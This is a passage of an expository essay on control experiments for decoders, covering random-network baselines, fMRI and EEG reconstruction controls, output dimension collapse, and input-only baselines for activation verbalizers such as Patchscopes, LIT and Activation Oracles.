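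Comparison with the null networks revealed those concepts. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump that spreads out, probes reached an $R^2$ of almost 1 on every network. The network trained on the heat equation had solved it to within 0.1 percent, so poor training doesn't explain why probes did no better on it than on the others. The concept was too easy for the comparison to detect any learning.

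Patil and colleagues then recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations with sharper features. All five held. The probes scored as follows on the last hidden layer:

| Equation | Term | $R^2$, trained network | $R^2$, 95th percentile of null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Burgers | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 |
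| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

They also predicted that trained networks would not beat the nulls by the required margin on the size of the solution, $|u|$, because any network can represent it easily. The results matched this prediction, which makes the successes more convincing because it shows that the procedure doesn't favour trained networks on every concept.

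The evidence for the diffusion terms is stronger than for the advection terms. A simple polynomial in position, time and the network's output predicted the advection terms with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.96, so a probe could mostly have computed them from the solution. For the diffusion terms, the polynomial's $R^2$ was only 0.36 to 0.70.

A network could beat the null networks without having learned its equation. In an earlier part of the study, networks for a fast-moving wave failed badly, with a relative error of 0.98, but a probe on them still exceeded the threshold for three of four concepts.

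### Reading digits from a random encoder

The trained network's advantage can also depend on which property the probe has to predict, even within one task. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained networks to read the digits of a number $n$ and write the next number in its Collatz sequence, which is $n/2$ if $n$ is even and $3n+1$ if it is odd. An encoder reads the digits and a decoder writes the answer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez then tested how well linear probes could predict properties of the number from the encoder's features.

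In base 8, the remainder of $n$ after division by 8 is the last digit. The remainder after division by 16 also depends on whether the second-to-last digit is odd. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8, and its remainder after division by 16 is $5 + 8 = 13$. A probe can get this from the digits without a network. The leading digit of the answer is harder, because a carry can travel through several positions to reach it.

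| Features given to the probe | Remainder after division by 16 | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

A perfect score for the remainder is therefore no evidence that the encoder learned any arithmetic. The trained encoder does score higher than the untrained one on the leading digit, but random weights already give most of the improvement over raw digits. Random layers combine digits in many arbitrary ways, and some of these happen to help a linear probe. Comparing the trained encoder only with raw digits would overstate what it had learned.

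Gomezjurado Gonzalez also froze encoders and trained a new decoder on each one to produce complete answers. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder got 96 percent of new numbers right using the trained encoder and 27 percent using the random one. With 50,000 numbers, accuracy exceeded 98 percent with both encoders after 4,000 steps and was slightly higher with the random one. Given enough examples, the decoder could learn the arithmetic itself. However, the larger experiment put the trained encoder at some disadvantage, because the inputs were one digit longer than those the encoder had trained on.

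Training new decoders on saved checkpoints of the encoder showed when it became useful. Each decoder was given 1,000 examples and 1,000 training steps. Decoders reached 30 percent on the encoder from step 2,000, 60 percent on the one from step 50,000 and 93 percent on the one from step 200,000. The original network began to handle new numbers reliably at about step 44,000, so its encoder kept improving well after that. This experiment used only one random seed.

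### Losing to random weights

Photographs can be reconstructed better from the features of a random network than from those of a trained one. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, showed this with VGG-19 by adjusting a noise image until it produced the same features as the photograph. The difference was greater for deeper layers. For their preferred network, they tried several sets of random weights for each layer and kept those that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, but random weights without this selection also gave lower errors than trained ones.

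*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found the same with a trained decoder, which is closer to TCNL's design. The reconstruction error on new photographs rose sharply in the deeper layers of VGG-16 with trained weights, but only slowly with random weights. The features after the fifth block of layers still contain 115,200 numbers, compared with 154,587 in the photograph, so random weights can preserve much of the detail that training for classification discards. In AlexNet, the difference between trained and random weights was very small at the third layer.

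In the forensic artist analogy, a random network is like a courier who delivers a photograph of the man in a sealed envelope. The artist will draw a better likeness from the photograph than from any witness's description, even though the courier has never seen the face and the witness may remember it well.

If decoders draw better heads from a random VGG-11 than from a trained one, the trained network may still have learned more about heads while keeping less information about the exact shade of each pixel. Training the decoders on fewer pictures can help test this. A decoder trained on 2,500 head pictures might learn to find heads in whatever detail the random network preserves, but with 50 pictures it would depend more on features that already pick out the head. In the arithmetic experiment, the trained encoder's advantage appeared only with the smaller training set.

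Untrained networks are a simpler comparison when no input passes through them. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) gave a decoder only the similarities between the weights of a digit classifier's ten output neurons, in scrambled order. The decoder had to name the digit one of the neurons represented. With untrained classifiers, it scored 10 percent, which is chance, because it had no image from which to recover the answer.

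### Beating random weights

Lässig's trained classifiers show that a higher decoder score doesn't necessarily mean a network has learned more. The decoder scored about 25 percent on classifiers with ordinary training and 75 percent on classifiers trained with dropout, although both kinds recognised handwritten digits almost equally well. When a decoder instead predicted an input pixel's distance from the centre of the image, it did better on the classifiers with ordinary training, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 against 0.70. The two training methods arranged the weights differently, and which arrangement was easier to decode depended on what the decoder was predicting.

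A trained network can also beat a random one just by encoding the class. In the earlier single-pixel example, knowing the class lowered the MSE from 1,200 to 400. Suppose a small decoder has an MSE of 400 with a trained classifier and 900 with a random network. With enough random networks, the difference would be highly significant, but the decoder might have learned only that the animal is a horse from the trained network. A classifier trained on class labels alone has the same advantage, so it is a better comparison for testing concept supervision.

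## Replacing, narrowing and withholding the signal

Changing the network means training a new decoder for every comparison. An experimenter can instead keep the network fixed, change what reaches the decoder, and measure how much worse the drawings get. In the forensic artist example, this could mean replacing the witness with someone who never saw the man, limiting the real witness to three words, or asking her to describe a kind of face the artist has never practised drawing.

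Neuroscientists who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have developed these controls furthest, partly because they can't randomise a brain's weights. In their experiments, the brain corresponds to the network and the scan to the network's features.

### From a scan to a picture

A person looks at photographs in a scanner while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Each photograph yields one number per voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. A translator converts these numbers into latent features, the numbers an artificial network would compute from the photograph itself. A generator turns the latent features into a picture. The translator and the generator together make up the decoder.

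Brain-Diffuser, which Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) introduced in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, works in two stages:

1. A ridge regression, which is a linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights, predicts the latent features of an autoencoder. The autoencoder draws a rough first guess of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Two more ridge regressions predict CLIP's features for the photograph and for its captions. A diffusion model adds noise to the first guess and removes it again, guided by these features, to produce a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

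Ozcelik and VanRullen trained only the regressions. They used brain scans from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), each of whom viewed 8,859 training photographs and 982 test photographs. For a photograph of an airliner on a runway, the method drew an airliner facing the right way from each person's scans.

### Replacing the scan

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested how much such pictures depend on the brain data by shuffling the scans. For each voxel separately, they randomly reordered its values across all the test photographs. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the "scan" for a photograph of a giraffe now combined values recorded for hundreds of other photographs.

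Shirakawa and colleagues fed the shuffled scans to a 2023 method by Takagi and Nishimoto, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each test photograph and kept the one most similar to it. When Shirakawa and colleagues selected pictures the same way, they got convincing ones from scans that contained no information about the photographs.

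The selection added information, because finding the most similar picture requires knowing the right answer. Suppose each picture independently shows one of 40 equally common subjects. A single picture has the right subject 2.5 percent of the time, and the best of five has it $1-(39/40)^5$, or 12 percent, of the time. Across 982 test photographs, that gives about 117 successes, more than enough to fill a figure. Five pictures from the same scan are probably more alike than independent ones, so the real gain may be smaller. Selection therefore lowers the likelihood ratio that Kamitani and Shirakawa use. This discredits the selected pictures as evidence, but it doesn't show that real scans contribute nothing. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select their pictures this way.

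Systems that turn electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, into text have failed a similar test. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, used EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. A small network converted the EEG for each word into inputs for a pretrained language model, which had to write the sentence. The researchers trained and tested every system on both real EEG and random numbers. They ran each test both with the model continuing from its own words and with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at every step.

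The BLEU-1 scores below are for two language models, BART and T5. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of the model's words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, own words | T5, teacher forcing | T5, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 43.50 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 43.53 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 43.47 | 15.95 |
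| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 43.63 | 15.54 |

Teacher forcing roughly tripled the scores, while replacing the EEG with noise made almost no difference. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a lukewarm film review, the EEG version of BART wrote about a man's election to the House of Representatives.

T5 may be a partial exception. When it predicted each word from its own previous words, the version trained on EEG scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise, both here and with a second set of texts. But on the second set, a T5 that had never received EEG scored within half a point of the EEG-trained version. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing in evaluation and produce nothing useful without it.

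Testing a decoder on noise after training it on real scans shows whether it depends on its input. However, the decoder may produce unusually bad output because noise is unlike its training inputs, which would exaggerate the value of the signal. A decoder trained on noise can learn the best response to an uninformative input, such as a typical picture from the training set, so its score is a fairer floor, meaning the score a decoder reaches with no useful signal.

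Another way to keep the input realistic is to use a real scan from the wrong photograph. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose doing this twice, once with a scan from any other photograph and once with a scan from another photograph in the same category. Suppose a method's pictures of giraffes have an average similarity to their targets of 0.70 with the right scans, 0.66 with scans from other giraffe photographs and 0.50 with scans from any other photographs. The right scans add 0.20, of which 0.16 comes from the category and 0.04 from the particular giraffe. Zhang and colleagues also propose a normalised version of this difference, though they haven't validated it on independent data.

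For drawn heads, the equivalent is to give the decoder the features of a different horse. If the drawing still matches the original horse about as well, the decoder is drawing a typical horse. If the match gets much worse, the decoder uses the features, but they may only be a copy of the photograph.

*Neurons++* (2026), a method for reconstructing images and video, includes smaller interventions. It perturbs the scan and switches off or amplifies individual brain regions to check whether the output depends on them.

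### Narrowing the channel

Researchers can replace the signal to test whether it matters, and narrow it to measure how much of it the decoder needs. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) inserted a bottleneck into Brain-Diffuser. A linear map compressed each scan of about 14,000 voxels into a short list of numbers, and a second map predicted all the latent features from that list. They trained the two maps together so that the bottleneck could keep the information most useful for reconstruction, and repeated the experiment with lists of different lengths.

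With only 50 numbers, the method kept most of its performance on four measures. DreamSim is a learned measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and the CLIP score compares CLIP's summaries of the two pictures. Mayo and colleagues also measured the ceiling, which is the score with a perfect signal, and the floor.

| Measure | Performance kept with 50 numbers | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
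| DreamSim | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 95% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM | 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 89% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The researchers set the floor by training and running the bottlenecked method on random numbers instead of scans. They set the ceiling by giving the generator the true latent features of the test photographs, without using the scans or the translator. No translator could be expected to do much better with the same generator.

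Without these two values, the scores are easy to misread. An SSIM of 0.28 is close to the best this generator can do, although it looks poor, and a CLIP score of 0.50 is only slightly above the 0.48 that noise gives. The floor also affects the percentages. If they are ratios of raw scores, as the wording suggests, and the full method has a CLIP score of 0.80, a version trained on pure noise would count as keeping 60 percent of the performance. Wang and Zhu measured neither limit for their drawings.

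The method did not make full use of even the 50 numbers, since about 16 independent directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in them, compared with 2,257 in the scans. Mayo and colleagues trained probes on bottlenecks of different sizes. The probes could read brightness, contrast and the amount of edge detail from very small bottlenecks, and their results on these features soon stopped improving with size. The class of the largest object became easier to read as the bottleneck grew. The translator relied on the same part of early visual cortex at every bottleneck size. These results are consistent with the scan supplying a rough layout and some information about the subject, and the generator supplying the rest.

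But a narrow bottleneck doesn't prove that the prior filled in everything else. Neighbouring voxels respond in similar ways, and much of the variation in a scan is noise, so 14,000 voxels may contain only a few dozen useful numbers about a photograph. Fifty 32-bit numbers can also hold 1,600 bits, while naming one of 40 subjects takes only 5.3. Scanner noise makes most of that capacity unusable, but a neural network's features have no such noise, so a decoder could pack much more into each number. With a network, the experimenter would have to round the numbers or add noise to them before their count was a useful measure of how much information they carry.

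Narrowing is also informative only when the method being tested does clearly better than noise. Mayo and colleagues applied narrowing to a system by Tang and colleagues that reconstructs language from whole-brain scans of about 90,000 numbers. A bottleneck of 1,000 numbers kept 50 percent of the performance on a measure of similar meaning and only 20 to 26 percent on two measures of matching words. But the system's full performance was already close to that of noise, so small changes in the score produce large changes in these percentages. They are therefore weak evidence that the system uses much more of the brain than Brain-Diffuser does.

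### Checking the generator separately

Feeding true latent features to the generator, which Shirakawa and colleagues call a recovery check, also shows where a method loses information. Given true features, the methods of Takagi and Nishimoto and of Ozcelik and VanRullen produced pictures that had the right subject but didn't look much like the photographs. The autoencoder in Brain-Diffuser recovered its targets well, so the loss occurred when the diffusion model generated images from CLIP features.

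These generators would therefore miss visual detail even if the brain contained it and the translation were perfect. The pictures can still be useful illustrations of what a person was looking at, as Shirakawa and colleagues acknowledge, but they shouldn't count as reconstructions of what the person saw.

They ran the same check on iCNN, an older method that Shen and colleagues published in 2019. Its translator predicts features at many layers of VGG19, an image classifier. The method then adjusts a picture until its VGG19 features match the predicted ones. When given the true features instead, iCNN produced pictures that closely resembled the photographs.

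### Withholding a concept

A decoder can score well on new photographs if they closely resemble its training photographs. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of the NSD photographs, they found only about 40 clusters, most of which they could describe with a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely matched a training photograph in both subject and layout.

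They first tested whether the translator could tell a test photograph from the training photographs. For each test scan, they compared the predicted features with the true features of that photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. A prediction succeeded only if it was closest to the test photograph. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features succeeded almost 0 percent of the time. The test is hard, because a prediction could capture the subject and layout and still be closer to a similar training photograph. But it isn't impossible, since the VGG19 middle-layer features that iCNN predicts had moderate success.

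They then withheld whole concepts. To test photographs of skiing, for example, they trained the translator without any photographs from the skiing cluster. A control translator trained on the same number of photographs, with skiing allowed, so a smaller training set couldn't explain a difference. They scored both translators in two ways:

- **Cluster identification** compares the predicted features with the average features of each of the 40 clusters and asks whether the right cluster is closest. Chance is 2.5 percent.
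- **Pairwise identification** compares the prediction with the true features of the test photograph and of one other test photograph, and asks which is closer. Chance is 50 percent.

When the concept was withheld, cluster identification fell sharply for every cluster, often to 0 percent, but pairwise identification often stayed above chance. With only the pairwise score, researchers could have concluded that the translator generalised to new concepts.

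The two scores can differ because the pairwise test requires only a relative match. If a translator has never had a skiing photograph, it may place a skier among the surfers. That is the wrong cluster, but it is closer to a skier than to a plate of pizza, so the translator wins that comparison. Shirakawa and colleagues also derived the pairwise score of a decoder that knows nothing except the category. With $k$ equally common categories and an accuracy of $q$ between categories, it is

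$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q .$$

A decoder that never confuses two categories ($q=1$) but cannot tell apart photographs within a category, such as two of giraffes, scores 75 percent with two categories and 95 percent with ten.

Withholding a cluster may not remove the concept completely. A photograph of a mountain village with a skier in the background could belong to another cluster and remain in the training set. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) therefore uses human annotations to remove every training photograph that contains any member of a broad category, such as animals. It removes them only from the data of the person being tested, and other people's data may still include the category. This deliberately favours existing methods, so any failure is stronger evidence against them.

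In all these experiments, the experimenters withhold the concept only from the translator. The image generator has learned from vast numbers of internet pictures and can draw a skier. CLIP and the diffusion models may even have been trained on the test photographs, because NSD's pictures come from a public collection. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest testing with pictures that have never been online. With a classifier trained on horses and cows, the experimenter would have to withhold the concept from the network as well as the translator before claiming that the whole system can handle something new.

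### Output dimension collapse

The failure on withheld clusters follows partly from the algebra of ridge regression. Let the rows of $X$ be the training scans and the rows of $Y$ the latent features of the training photographs. For a new scan $x$, the translator predicts

$$\hat{y} = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights and $y_i$ is the feature list of training photograph $i$. The new scan affects only the numbers $m_i$. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs' features, whatever the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call the resulting confinement to the training examples output dimension collapse.

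Suppose there are three latent features, and the training photographs form two clusters, giraffes at $(1,0,0)$ and aeroplanes at $(0,1,0)$. Any weighted sum of these has zero as its third number. If a skier's true features are $(0,0,1)$, the translator can't predict them, even if some voxel responds strongly to skiers and nothing else. It might predict $(0.3, 0.2, 0)$, and the generator would draw something like a giraffe. Real clusters have some spread, so the third number would vary a little in training, but the penalty and the noise in the scans make it hard for the translator to learn from such small variations.

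This also helps explain why shuffled scans yield convincing pictures. A translator confined to the training clusters turns even a meaningless scan into features near familiar subjects, and the test photographs show the same subjects.

Collapse doesn't require clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that 1,200 training photographs can span at most 1,200 dimensions, while the latent features they studied have about a million. They measured the damage by finding the weighted sum of training features closest to each test photograph's true features, $\hat{y}^{\text{opt}}$. The squared error then splits into two parts:

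$$\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{y}-\hat{y}^{\text{opt}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}^{\text{opt}}-y\rVert^2 .$$

The second part is unavoidable, however informative the scans are. In the skier example, $\hat{y}^{\text{opt}}$ is $(0,0,0)$, so the total error is $0.13 + 1 = 1.13$, of which 88 percent is unavoidable. On real data with 1,200 training photographs, the unavoidable part was 70 percent of the error for natural photographs and 40 percent for artificial shapes. A researcher can calculate the unavoidable part before scanning anyone, because it depends only on the pictures' latent features.

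The same limit applies to a linear decoder that draws heads. If it trains on 2,500 head pictures with 49,152 numbers each, it can only output weighted sums of those pictures. A bad drawing of an unfamiliar head may therefore result from the decoder's training set, even if the network has the information. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear decoders. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect these may be even more prone to collapse because they fit their training data more closely, but they didn't test this.

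### Decoders that do generalise

A decoder can pass a withholding test. Shirakawa and colleagues also ran the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset with 1,200 training photographs. Its test set contains photographs from other categories and artificial shapes, which don't appear in training. Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser produced realistic but wrong pictures, even for simple geometric shapes. The older iCNN, which has no text-guided generator, gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

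Kamitani helped develop iCNN and co-wrote the critique, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Mayo and colleagues, who work elsewhere, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about the strength of Brain-Diffuser's prior.

A still older experiment, by Miyawaki and colleagues in 2008, shows how a decoder can generalize far beyond its training examples. They trained local decoders to predict the contrast at different places in a 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares. The training set contained only 400 random patterns out of $2^{100}$ possible ones, but the combined decoders could reconstruct crosses and letters. They could do this because each decoder had been trained on both black and white at its own location, and a new letter only combined those local values in a new way.

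Simulations support this explanation. Shirakawa and colleagues trained ridge regressions on 500,000 artificial examples each, varying only the number of clusters. Regressions trained on few clusters never identified a new one, and more examples from the same clusters would not have helped. With enough clusters, the regressions identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of latent dimensions, so the training examples had to cover the directions in which pictures vary, but not every combination of them.

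The translator's design can also help. iCNN selects a separate set of voxels for each latent feature. If two features were always equal in training, a ridge regression that uses the same voxels for both must always predict equal values, whereas separate sets of voxels allow the predictions to differ. This can't help with the skier example, where the third feature never varied. On real scans, Otsuka and colleagues found that selecting voxels reduced the error only modestly when predicting VGG19's features, and not at all when predicting CLIP's. They attribute much of the remaining error to noise in the scans.

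### Reconstructing imagined pictures

These questions are harder to settle when people imagine a picture instead of looking at one, because the signal is weaker and nobody else can observe the target. Researchers usually ask people to recall a picture they memorised earlier, then compare the reconstruction with the original.

In 2024, Koide-Majima and colleagues reported a major advance in reconstructing images from brain activity. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reran the published code in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*. The original main figures had shown only one person's results, and reconstructions were noticeably worse for the other people and for pictures the original study had left out. Results also varied between runs, and repeated attempts never consistently matched the quality of the published examples. Shirakawa and colleagues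 can't prove that anyone picked the best runs, but the choice of person and pictures alone makes the examples unrepresentative.

Shirakawa and colleagues also found that the evaluation was circular. The method adjusts each picture to match CLIP features predicted from the scan, and the original study scored its pictures in that same feature space. When they reconstructed pictures from the CLIP features alone, the results looked very different from the targets. Pairwise identification was still about 75 percent when they compared CLIP features, but it fell almost to chance when they compared pixels.

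Good results with pictures that people see may not carry over to pictures they imagine. Zhang and colleagues compiled results from two earlier reports in which judges chose which of two pictures matched a reconstruction's target, with chance at 50 percent. MindEye2, a recent method, scored 83 percent for seen pictures and 57 percent for imagined ones. Another method, MIRAGE, fell only from 84 to 78 percent. MindEye2 may depend on details that are missing from the weaker brain signal produced by imagining. The brain may also encode imagined pictures differently, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

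The MIRAGE study controlled well for how realistic the pictures looked. The wrong option in each pair was a picture that the same method had generated from a random brain pattern, so judges couldn't succeed just by choosing the more realistic picture, although they could still succeed by recognising the category.

Such controls are still uncommon. Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of imagined pictures, including some that predicted only labels, against a list of proposed reporting standards. One fully reported a control with an uninformative signal, and five partially reported one. None reported a recovery check or an analysis of how much the training and test pictures overlapped, although researchers could add both to existing studies without scanning anyone again.

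## Giving the decoder the input but not the network

Replacing a scan with noise removes both the photograph and whatever the brain did with it, so a network that passed the photograph on unchanged would also seem to matter in this test. An input-only baseline removes only the network's contribution, by giving the decoder the original input and no features. If the decoder does as well this way as it does with features, its good output is no evidence that the network added anything. The raw digits in the Collatz experiment served as this kind of baseline.

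Researchers have developed this control furthest for verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in words. The model under study, called the target, reads a text, and the experimenter can give the verbalizer that text instead of the target's activations.

### How a verbalizer receives activations

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a method that requires no training:

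1. Run the target on a text that ends in, say, "Italy", and save the activation $h$ of the last word at one layer.
2. If the two models differ, convert the activation with a function $f$.
3. Run the verbalizer on a second prompt, such as "The capital of x is", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation of "x" with $f(h)$ and let the verbalizer finish the sentence.

The second prompt doesn't contain the first text, so the answer can depend on that text only through the inserted activation. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the verbalizer's remaining layers can add information. If the activation encodes only "Italy", those layers can supply "Rome".

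In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) developed latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer first. They gave the target an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary request. Another language model wrote questions and answers about how the target would behave. They then trained a copy of the target to answer these questions from the target's layer-15 activations, which they inserted at the copy's first layer. In some examples they withheld the activations of the instruction itself, because the copy could have read the instruction's words directly from them.

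Pan and colleagues also compared LIT with GPT-4 at identifying the persona that a hidden instruction had given the target. LIT did 18.7 percentage points better on the harder of two persona lists, but GPT-4 received only the text of the conversation, while the target had also read the instruction. The comparison shows that the target's activations kept some of the instruction, which is part of the input. A proper input-only baseline has to receive everything the network received.

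### Questions that need no activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a matched baseline on six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the verbalizer. In the baseline, the same model received the text and the question in words. A response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

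| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only | Text recovered from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
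| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the activations gave LIT no advantage over the text. LIT did better than the text-only model on the two athlete tasks, but that model tended to give long answers, which may have run past the 20-token limit. The average for Patchscopes is less stable, since it rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same code in a different order.

The last column tests whether LIT could have got the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Reconstructions from the activations of every word were almost verbatim. Those from a single activation, which is all Patchscopes receives, were much less accurate. For example, "Pizza Hut Park" became "the Emirates Stadium". Answers based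 on the best single-activation reconstructions were still as good as those of Patchscopes on three tasks, but much worse for athletes and stars.

LIT could therefore have recovered the text and answered from facts it had learned itself, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did. The tie also doesn't show that the target lacks the facts. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so it has learned the same currencies and can compute much the same activations from the text. An experiment can only show which model supplied the facts in an answer if the two models have learned different facts.

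### Planting facts in one model

For this purpose, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 fictional people with six attributes each, including country, favourite food and favourite sport. They generated 500 biographies and interviews per person and trained target models on them. They then gave a target the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person. The results for country of origin were as follows:

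| Version | Example | Text only | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible attributes | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented names and attributes | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, LIT scores twice as high as the text-only model, but it was apparently relying on the names rather than reading the target's knowledge. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, LIT's answers matched the original, stereotypical countries 94 percent of the time. LIT probably beat the text-only model because its training had taught it to answer briefly. With another model, Ministral 8B, LIT scored 1.00 on the plausible version, against 0.03 for the text-only model, but only 0.01 on the shuffled version. An input-only baseline can therefore be misleading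 unless it has had the same training in answering questions as the verbalizer.

On the invented version, LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0.00 for all six attributes, although the target had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music, while an untrained Llama scored zero.

They then reversed the mismatch by training the verbalizer on people from a larger invented set and using an ordinary Llama, which had never encountered any of them, as the target. A verbalizer that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero. LIT scored 0.45 on favourite food, and Patchscopes scored 0.50 on favourite board game.

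Either result alone could have another explanation. The zeros might mean that LIT was poor at reading unfamiliar information, or that the target recalls a person's favourite food only when asked about it, so the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" never contain it. The high scores in the reversed test might be largely due to chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. If ten answers were equally common, always giving the same one would be right 10 percent of the time, and it could be right more often if some answers were more common. Patchscopes also gets 32 attempts at each question, one for every layer where the activation can be inserted, and needs only one to be correct. With ten equally common answers, 32 independent guesses would include the right one 97 percent of the time.

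The results are harder to dismiss together. In one test, the target's knowledge wasn't enough for the verbalizer to answer correctly, while in the other the verbalizer could give correct answers that the target didn't know. Poor reading of the target can't explain why the verbalizer names invented foods that the target has never encountered. Chance can raise the number of correct answers, but it can't supply the invented words, which had to come from the verbalizer.

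Li and colleagues also paired a target that had learned the facts with a verbalizer that had learned about other people from the same invented world. LIT averaged 0.24 over the six attributes with this target and 0.27 with the target that hadn't learned the facts. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. Both tests used the short answer lists, so the lists can't hide a large benefit from what the target had learned. But a linear probe trained on the activations of the target that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25, so those activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. The evidence that verbalizers can supply facts the target hasn't learned is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail to use information in the activations.

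The short lists had also distorted an earlier result. On the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, which seemed to show that it was reading information from the network. But a text-only model scored 0.19 on both when Li and colleagues gave it 32 attempts per question.

### Verbalizers with more training

One reply to these results is that the verbalizers needed better training. Patchscopes involves no training, and LIT was trained on only 16,732 examples. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that untrained verbalizers do much worse than trained ones, especially at retrieving facts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) asked verbalizers about the content of short texts and scored their answers from 0 to 1. Patchscopes averaged 0.03, and a verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method averaged 0.48.

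*Activation Oracles* increased the training to about a million examples. Besides the questions about system prompts, these include yes-or-no questions about texts and predictions of the words before or after a given activation. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation $v_i$. After the second layer, the activation is scaled to the length of the placeholder's own activation $h_i$ and added to it:

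$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The oracles' developers tested them on their own version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and shuffled attributes. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, which didn't know these people. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These results are better than LIT's near-zero scores on shuffled facts, but part of the improvement could come from better guesses about which foods and sports are common.

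Planted secret words are harder to guess. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 had learned to give hints about a different word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time from prompts that didn't contain it, versus 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report 47 percent accuracy on a secret-word task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, they kept 19 percent of the cases, and 94 percent of those answers were right. Always guessing the same word couldn't produce this result, because the right word differs between models.

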